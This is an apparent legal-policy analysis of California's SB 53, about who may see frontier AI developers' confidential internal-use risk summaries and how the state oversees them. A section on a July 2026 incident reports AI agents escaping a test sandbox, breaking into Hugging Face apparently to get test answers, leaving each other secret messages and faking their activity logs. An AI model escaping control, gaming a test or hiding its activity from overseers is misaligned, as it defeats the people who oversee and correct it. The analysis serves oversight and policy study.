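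The omission may also be an accident. The July bill would have made the assessments public, so no one would have needed permission to share them. When the drafters made the summaries confidential in September, they may have overlooked the sharing clause.

No lawyer or official seems to have argued publicly for either reading, and the legislative record is little help. The California State Assembly's September committee analysis says only that the summaries go to Cal OES "and are confidential". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press article, reports that Senator Wiener could not recall the details when asked why the late amendments were made. His spokesperson later declined to name the people and organisations involved.

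The text is probably best read as letting Cal OES show a summary only to a particular person who needs it for a particular task. Subdivision (e) lets Cal OES send an incident report to a whole institution, such as the Legislature, without establishing that any particular member needs it, but Cal OES has no such permission for summaries. A cautious agency lawyer might still advise against sharing summaries at all, since Cal OES is more likely to get into trouble for disclosing a confidential file than for withholding it.

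### Cal OES and its cybersecurity center

The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists two posts that the Governor's budget proposed for SB 53 work at Cal OES. The people who fill them would probably be the first to read the summaries.

Other organisations also work in the cybersecurity center that hosts the Cal OES portal. Under the law that governs it, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, the center consists of representatives of Cal OES and 15 other named organisations, including the Attorney General's office, the Highway Patrol, the University of California, a utilities association, the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security. The director of Cal OES can add more. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* describes a smaller group, in which the agency works with the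 Department of Technology, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol.

The center mainly shares information about cyber threats among these organisations and many others, so it is a slightly awkward place to keep files that Cal OES must restrict to a few people. The law requires the center to protect sensitive information and business confidentiality when it shares anything, but it doesn't settle who counts as "personnel" under SB 53.

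Belonging to the center surely doesn't give someone a specific need to know. An FBI representative who works on ransomware, for example, has no obvious reason to read about an AI company's internal models. But if Cal OES treated everyone at the center as its own personnel, an FBI employee could read a summary there, even though SB 53 doesn't expressly permit sending summaries to the federal government.

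It is also unclear whether outside contractors can read the summaries. An emergency agency may need a specialist in AI evaluation to tell it whether a company's tests support its conclusion, and "personnel" could include or exclude such an adviser. Another 2025 law explicitly covers contractors. It requires the cybersecurity center to write, by 1 January 2027, a playbook for sharing information about AI and cyber threats. Threat information shared under the playbook may go only to "state employees and state contractors" whom the state has approved as necessary recipients.

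SB 53 mentions neither group. One could argue that this excludes them, since the Legislature names contractors when it wants to include them, or that "personnel" is broad enough to cover both. The practical case for including them is good, provided that Cal OES checks for conflicts of interest. Many of the people best qualified to assess a frontier model work for its developer or a competitor, or hope to.

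### The Governor and the Department of Technology

The sharing clause suggests that the Governor cannot automatically read everything Cal OES holds, even though the agency is part of the Governor's office and the Governor appoints its director. The clause allows Cal OES to send incident reports to the Governor, and that permission would be unnecessary if being in charge of the agency already gave access.

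The Governor's claim to read a summary would be strongest in an emergency. Suppose a model had escaped its company's control, and the Governor had to decide whether to proclaim a state of emergency. If the company's last summary described which systems the model could reach, the Governor or a close adviser would have a specific need to read it.

A policy adviser drafting new AI legislation has a weaker claim to see the summaries. The Governor's staff consulted Cal OES before recommending stricter rules in November 2026, and the agency could have told them where it thought the law was weak without showing them a summary. Such advice can still reveal what a summary contains. If an official who reads the summaries warns that companies are relying on a certain kind of monitoring, a colleague may be able to guess which company prompted the warning.

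The Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which depend on computing power and revenue. It must consider international standards, federal law and the views of academics, industry and others, but this provision does not mention the summaries. The department could probably do this job without them.

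The administration has described the job more broadly. In a later agenda, the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) reports that the administration wanted the department to assess the risks that frontier models pose to the state and its residents. The budget included one manager as the main liaison with Cal OES, the Attorney General and the Government Operations Agency. A person assessing those risks would have more reason to request the summaries than one reviewing a computing-power threshold. But the broader description comes from a budget request, and SB 53 itself calls only for advice on the definitions.

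### The Attorney General

Outside Cal OES, the Attorney General has the best claim under the act to read the summaries, because only the Attorney General can sue a company for failing to send one or for making a materially false statement in one. Cal OES must at least tell the Attorney General's office when a filing is missing, and the office could hardly prove a summary false without reading it. Under the strict reading, the state's only enforcer would have to get the summary from a source other than Cal OES.

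SB 53 does not make the Attorney General a recipient of the summaries or require Cal OES to refer suspicious ones. The Attorney General would see one only if a Cal OES official suspected a problem and shared the summary, or if the Attorney General's lawyers heard of a problem elsewhere and asked for the file.

The Attorney General can also get information from the company by subpoena. Sections 11180 and 11181 of the Government Code let the head of a state department issue subpoenas when investigating matters within the department's jurisdiction, and the Attorney General heads the Department of Justice. A subpoena could cover the full assessment as well as the summary, and the assessment would be more useful than anything Cal OES is likely to have. The Attorney General's lawyers would want to compare the two documents to prove that a summary misled the state.

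Subpoenas can be slow when a company resists. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

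These are allegations, and SB 53 may not have required a summary covering those tests. But if OpenAI described the tests to Cal OES, the summary could show whether the company gave the state the same assurance. A false assurance to Cal OES could be a separate violation of SB 53.

The Attorney General's office might also need to read the summaries to defend Cal OES in court. Its lawyers represent state agencies, so they would probably handle the case if a newspaper sued Cal OES for the summaries. Their access would not automatically entitle their colleagues in consumer protection to use the summaries against a company.

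### Legislators and the State Auditor

CalMatters reported in 2025 that Cal OES would share incident reports with legislators and the Governor, possibly with trade secrets redacted. The act permits Cal OES to share these reports but does not require it to, and it gives legislators no comparable way to get the summaries. A legislator who oversees Cal OES could claim a specific need to know, but overseeing an agency does not usually require reading every file it holds.

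Legislative committees can subpoena witnesses and documents. Cal OES could respond to a subpoena by claiming the *official information privilege*, which protects information a public employee acquired in confidence (section 1040 of California's Evidence Code). The privilege applies to legislative hearings as well as trials, because the Evidence Code covers any proceeding in which the law can compel testimony. A dispute over the privilege could take months, so a committee might do better to ask Cal OES's director how many people have access to the summaries and what they do with them. The director could answer both questions without disclosing a summary.

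Legislators could also ask a company for its summary. SB 53 requires Cal OES to protect the document but does not forbid the company from sharing it, so a company that wanted to reassure a committee could give it a copy.

The State Auditor has a much firmer right to see the summaries. Section 8545.2 of the Government Code, in Counsel Stack's copy, gives the Auditor access to all the records of any state agency for an audit or investigation. A confidentiality law blocks that access only if it specifically refers to the Auditor's right and excludes it. SB 53 doesn't do this, so Cal OES would have to produce the summaries, and an official who refused would commit a misdemeanor.

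In a dispute over an audit authorised in 2016, California's Commission on Judicial Performance refused to give the Auditor its confidential files on complaints against judges, according to SCOCAblog's *Balancing judicial independence against public confidence*. The commission relied on its power under the state constitution to make its own confidentiality rules. Cal OES has only a statute to rely on, so the same argument would not help it.

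The Auditor could not publish the contents of the summaries. The Auditor's staff are subject to the same limits on release as Cal OES employees, and the California State Auditor's *Public Records Act Request* page warns that they too commit a misdemeanor if they disclose records restricted by law. But an audit could probably still report publicly whether the companies had filed on time, how many officials had access and whether anybody had read the files. The Joint Legislative Audit Committee can request audits, so legislators who cannot read a summary could use an audit to find out whether Cal OES is handling the summaries properly.

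An audit would be less likely to show whether the summaries are accurate. When the Auditor examines an agency, the law also lets the Auditor see the records of private companies that the agency reviews or regulates, but only to the extent that the agency's own staff can. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express right to see the assessment behind a summary, so this provision would not give the Auditor one either.

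The Department of Finance, another part of the Governor's administration, has a similar right to see the summaries, but only as part of an audit, evaluation, investigation or review. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 13293.1*, a confidentiality law blocks the department's access only if it does so expressly, and the same limits on release apply afterwards.

### Courts

Someone suing an AI company over harm from one of its models could subpoena Cal OES to find out what the company had told the state. Cal OES could again claim the official information privilege.

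The privilege is absolute if a state or federal statute forbids the disclosure. Otherwise, a judge weighs the need for confidentiality against the need to disclose the information in the interest of justice. Cal OES would argue that the need-to-know rule amounts to such a ban. The person suing would reply that the rule restricts access without forbidding disclosure to a court, and that an exemption from public records requests doesn't protect a document from a subpoena.

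The second argument seems better, because SB 53 does not mention court proceedings. If it is right, a judge could read the summary privately before deciding whether to order Cal OES to release it, and could limit who saw it afterwards. A summary showing that a company had known about a fault for months would be easier to obtain than one that only mentioned the model involved in the case.

Getting the document from the company would often be simpler. The official information privilege belongs to the public agency, so a company could not use it to withhold its own copy. The company could claim that the copy contained trade secrets, and a judge might then order the other side to keep it confidential. The company would also have the assessment, test results and emails about them, which would usually be better evidence than the summary.

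### Could Cal OES release a summary anyway?

Subdivision (f) exempts the summaries from the Public Records Act, so Cal OES can refuse requests for them. With many records, an agency must black out the exempt parts and release the rest. But SB 53 exempts the whole summary, so Cal OES can withhold even the harmless parts.

The exemption covers "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use". It does not mention related documents, such as a letter in which a company tells Cal OES that it will file twice a year instead of quarterly, or Cal OES's own rules on who may open the files. A requester could reasonably ask for both, although Cal OES might find another exemption that applied, particularly to details of its computer security.

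Exemptions in the Public Records Act generally allow an agency to withhold a record but don't forbid the agency to release it. If the exemption were SB 53's only protection, Cal OES could probably publish a summary when it thought the public should know. The need-to-know rule prevents this, because posting a summary online would give it to people with no specific need for it.

Under section 7921.505 of the Government Code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, an agency that gives an exempt record to one member of the public generally loses the right to withhold it from others. If an official gave a summary to one reporter, Cal OES could find it hard to refuse others who asked for it.

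Under the same section, an agency that shares an exempt record with another government agency does not lose the exemption if the recipient agrees to keep the record confidential. Only people authorised in writing by the head of the receiving agency may see it. This shows that the Legislature expects agencies to share exempt records sometimes, which gives some support to the permissive reading. The section does not prove that Cal OES may share these records, because it covers what happens to an exemption after sharing and does not itself grant permission to share.

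### What employees can report

An employee can take the same concerns to the Attorney General without going through Cal OES. SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations of the act or report that a company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

The sharing clause covers reports from employees but does not expressly cover the summaries, so who may see the information depends on how it reaches the state. If a summary reveals that a company's monitoring has stopped working, Cal OES has no express permission to tell the Legislature. But if a safety employee reports the same failure to the Attorney General, the Attorney General or Cal OES may pass that report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government. The information is equally sensitive either way, so it is hard to see a principled reason for the difference.

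Other employees have some protection as well. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency. An engineer outside the safety team who believed a summary was false could therefore report it to Cal OES or the Attorney General. The general law does not protect reports about dangers that break no law and, like SB 53, does not cover contractors.

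### The annual report

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report on critical safety incidents. The report does not cover the internal-use summaries.

Some information about internal use may still appear, because the incident form includes a question about it. Cal OES could report, for example, that two of the year's five incidents happened during internal use. The act does not require that breakdown, and Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

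The annual report would also leave out most of what the summaries cover. It includes an incident only if a company or a member of the public has reported it, it meets the act's high threshold, and Cal OES has reviewed the report. If a company told Cal OES every quarter that a model was getting around its controls, but no qualifying incident followed, the annual report would not have to mention it.

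## What has Cal OES done with the summaries so far?

Cal OES has opened a portal where companies can file the summaries, and the Governor asked for two staff to run it. Cal OES does not appear to have published how many summaries it has received, which companies sent them, or whether it has acted on any.

A company that filed at the end of each calendar quarter would have sent three summaries by early December 2026. Cal OES would hold 15 if five companies had done that, but it could also hold none. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local. She chairs the committee that handled the bill, so other outsiders are unlikely to know more.

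### The portal

The portal belongs to the agency's cybersecurity center. On its public page, Cal OES gives a link and a QR code, lists the two kinds of document people can submit (incident reports and internal-use summaries), and reprints subdivision (d) word for word. The page has no template or guidance on what a summary should contain. Companies may have to give particular details in the portal itself, but the public page doesn't mention any.

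The same page calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by developers. The summaries are mandatory but are unlikely to be standardised if each company chooses its own format. One company might report how often its monitoring catches sabotage, while another might report how many staff can use its strongest model. Officials would learn something about each company but couldn't compare the two.

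### Staff and money

The Governor's proposed budget for 2026-27 included two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, according to a March agenda of the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review. That is about 0.1% of the agency's 1,914 positions and 0.02% of its $3 billion budget. The proposal included slightly more, three positions and $668,000, for Cal OES to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations under another new law.

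The Attorney General's department, which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million for that work in the first year. That is nearly four-fifths of the two requests' total of about $2.8 million. Committee staff noted that the estimates legislators saw while considering the bill left out Cal OES's costs. The administration blamed late amendments.

The committee did not decide on the money in March, and it is unclear whether the final budget kept the two positions. The request was for the fiscal year starting on 1 July, six months after the act took effect, so existing staff presumably built the portal and handled anything that arrived before then.

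Five companies filing quarterly would produce 20 summaries a year. Two people could easily read these if they were short, but if each were as long as Anthropic's 186-page public report, the two would have 3,720 pages a year to read. They would also have to read incident reports from companies and the public.

At least one specialist has joined Cal OES. According to the author notes by Singer and colleagues, Michael Chen co-wrote the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* while at Oxford and is now at the agency. The notes don't describe his job, so it's unclear whether he reads the summaries. They also show that Anthropic has hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the *California Report* behind SB 53, and that OpenAI has hired Dean Ball, one of the Carnegie report's advisers.

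### A duty to receive, but not to review

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the critical safety incident reports that developers send, and allows it to review those from the public. The act has no similar provision for the internal-use summaries, and it does not require anyone to read them, respond to them, or check them against other evidence. According to the bill's digest, as reproduced by the law firm Sidley, Cal OES must set up a way for companies to submit the summaries. It must also restrict who can read them.

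The budget request also doesn't mention analysing the incident reports or the summaries. It describes the two positions as needed to establish "a mechanism" for the reports and another for the summaries.

Cal OES staff may well read every summary closely. The Legislature very likely intended someone to read them, and a court could consider that intent when interpreting the act. But if Cal OES stored the summaries unread, it would be hard to show that it had broken any specific rule. Cal OES can ask a company to clarify its summary, though the act does not expressly require the company to answer.

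Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that if internal-use assessments sit in "a state agency with limited authority", society bears the burden of the reporting but gets little of the benefit. They want such agencies to have rulemaking and investigative powers, and enough expert staff to make sense of what they receive.

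### Can an emergency agency judge them?

To judge a summary, an official has to know whether a test was hard enough, whether a model might have underperformed on purpose, and what the company should have tested but didn't. Few people can do this, and Cal OES had not needed such people before. Arnold and Llerena doubt that states in general have the resources, expertise or political legitimacy to handle the national-security side of frontier AI, and they expect the federal government to lead on it.

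Cal OES's recent record with complicated technology is not reassuring either. It has spent $456.6 million since 2019 on a new 9-1-1 system, which it paused in late 2024 after reports of lost and misrouted calls. Senate budget staff wrote that the agency's earlier updates "did not mention or understated significant challenges". The 9-1-1 system is a very different project, run by a different part of the agency, so its problems are weak evidence about how well Cal OES would read an AI company's report. They are a better reason for legislators to ask detailed questions about a programme whose documents they can't see.

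Defenders of the act can reply that Cal OES doesn't need to evaluate the science to use the summaries. An emergency planner reads a dam owner's inspection report to learn which towns might flood, and leaves the structural analysis to engineers. Similarly, Cal OES could learn from a summary that a company has a model able to attack power grids, and plan for that. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* praises the quarterly summaries, together with the incident reports and annual framework updates, as "a continuous feedback loop rather than a one-time compliance moment".

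The planning argument is good, but it works only if the summaries are specific. Dam safety systems also include engineers, whereas SB 53 assigns nobody to check the AI company's conclusions. Brookings' loop is also incomplete, because companies send information to the state but the act doesn't require the state to send any back.

A more modest defence is that an agency with no experience of frontier AI can only gain it by handling real documents. *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a critical first step. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online explainer, says the act "suddenly makes Cal OES an important governing body" for frontier AI. One year and two proposed positions are not much time or staff for taking on that role. The lack of visible results so far therefore doesn't prove that the agency can't do the job, but it also gives no reason to think that it can.

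### The July break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and the company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Agents built on these models escaped the isolated test environment. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

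Jonathan Snow, the deputy director in charge of Cal OES's homeland security division, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a reportable incident. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That answer was reasonable but not obvious. Since nobody had died or been injured, only the provision on deceptive models could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the public evidence of deception was unclear. KQED reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. They thought increased catastrophic risk was the hardest requirement to meet, because the break-in caused limited financial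 harm and no injuries.

The evidence of deception became stronger later in August, after Snow spoke. METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Cal OES does not seem to have said publicly whether it reconsidered the question. A report might still not have been required, because the deception also had to increase risk.

An internal-use summary has no such threshold, so the state might have learned something earlier from one. Suppose OpenAI had filed one on 30 June, 16 days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. (OpenAI's real filing dates, if it has any, are not public.) According to Mission Local, OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. In a frank summary, the company could have described that activity and explained that it was running hacking tests with an unreleased model whose filters were off. It could also have described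 how it kept the agents off the internet and how quickly it would notice if one got out.

The summary could not have named the flaw that let the agents escape, because OpenAI didn't know about it. Cal OES could not have warned Hugging Face either, because nobody had reason to expect it to be the target. A well-informed official might have asked what would happen if the isolation failed, but could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. The question alone might not have changed much in two weeks. The summary would probably have been more useful after the escape, as a dated record of what OpenAI knew and what it had told the state.

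SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to include any of this, given the act's gaps on testing and on risks that a company judges immaterial. A hacking test also assesses what a model could do in the wrong hands, so a company could summarise the results faithfully without considering whether the test itself was dangerous, as it was in July.

### The November lawsuit

The state used other means to seek information. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. His office also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

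Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. A useful summary would include a count like this, but it is not known whether any summary did.

The suit does not appear to depend on SB 53. Xinhua's account doesn't mention SB 53 or any filing with Cal OES. The state's unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, among others, so in principle Attorney General Bonta could use a breach of SB 53 to support that part of his case. He is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, while the penalty for one violation of SB 53 can reach $1 million, so he would have had some incentive to plead SB 53 violations directly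 if he thought he could prove them.

OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it is also a good argument for regular reports from all the labs, since the state can't subpoena every company each time it wants to know how testing is going. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had asked the state in August to strengthen the law, which it had opposed.

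### The Governor's plan and the audit laws

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also told agencies to speed up work on two bills he had recently signed, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both concern independent checking of AI systems, which SB 53 lacks. The recommendations that followed on 18 November go further, but they are not law.

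This is what each changes, going by the description from the Governor of California:

| | Internal use | Cal OES | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (signed) | No specific rule described | No new role described | Sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess models for safety and risk |
| AB 1405 (signed) | No specific rule described | No new role described | Creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity |
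| November recommendations (not law) | Independent testing during training and development, openness about automated AI research, and a power to cap AI that designs its successors | More incident reports, if it keeps its present role | Compulsory and continuing, against baseline standards set by the state |

The two signed laws should make it easier to find a trustworthy auditor, but the Governor's office does not describe either as requiring AI companies to hire one. If they did require it, the office's recommendation for mandatory oversight would be largely redundant. So companies can probably keep filing summaries that no outsider has checked.

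If the recommendations became law, an independent verifier could examine a model while only the company's staff were using it and compare the summary with its own findings. The proposed emergency power, which would let California order a company to shut down a dangerous model immediately, might matter even more to Cal OES. Whoever gave that order would need to know what the model could access and whether the shutdown procedure worked. At present, no official has to make a decision based on an internal-use summary.

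The announcement does not propose changing the summaries or specify which agency would order a shutdown. The Government Operations Agency wrote the report with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. The report's plan would cost the state and the companies far more than SB 53 does, and AEI's objection to prescriptive rules could also apply to baseline standards. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the plan's prospects depend on his successor and the Legislature.

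### Smaller repairs and what they would cost

Some of the other proposals would improve the summaries without building a new regulatory system.

The easiest option is a reporting template. Cal OES could publish one now, perhaps a page of questions drawn from the guide by Delaney and colleagues. It has no express power to make the template binding, so companies could ignore it, and those that used it might answer only its questions. Even so, if a company skipped a question about losing control of agents, Cal OES would see that it had chosen not to answer.

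A demanding template could also discourage companies from assessing risks. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only when it assesses a risk, and no rule sets a minimum for the assessment, the company has an incentive to assess less or not at all. The more the state asks for in a summary, the stronger this incentive becomes. They would therefore set minimum requirements for the assessments too. That would probably take legislation, and meeting them would take time from safety staff, who are already in short supply.

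The state could also close the gap between quarterly reports by requiring a company to send a two-sentence notice when it starts using a more capable model internally. The company would put its analysis in the next quarterly summary. METR has argued, as Arnold and Llerena report, that periodic reporting saves time and avoids pressure to rush an assessment before a launch. Requiring the full analysis as soon as internal use began would bring that pressure back. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar arrangement for incidents, with a simple notice first and a full report later.

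Embedded assessors, the outside evaluators whom Charnock and colleagues want working continuously inside AI companies, would do much more to show whether a summary is true. But qualified people are scarce, companies would have to trust them with valuable secrets, and evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to offend it. In the July investigation, OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done, but only between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. A state official would most want those subjects covered, so a law on embedded assessment would need to guarantee what assessors can examine as well as their presence in the company.

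Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They describe "trust but verify" as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims about risk. California has so far required the internal-use summaries without enacting a way to verify them. Cal OES would need a right to see the evidence behind a summary, or an independent auditor with that right, before it could verify much.

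Sharing the summaries more widely would take little extra work, because the company has already done most of the work by the time a summary exists. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of information about internal use, which they think may be the most likely source of anything relevant to national security. They would share it with governors, legislatures and the federal government, under clear confidentiality rules. Each new recipient adds some risk of a leak or theft, as the trade groups warned about Cal OES itself.

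The public could get an aggregate of the summaries, although a detailed one would be hard to anonymise with so few companies. Arnold and Llerena still favour letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that those that find problems aren't punished for looking for them. Cal OES could avoid most of the difficulty by publishing only how many companies had filed, how many summaries had arrived on time, and how many a qualified person had read. The exemption from the Public Records Act protects the reports but does not expressly cover these figures. From January 2027, Cal OES could include them in the annual incident report it already has to write.
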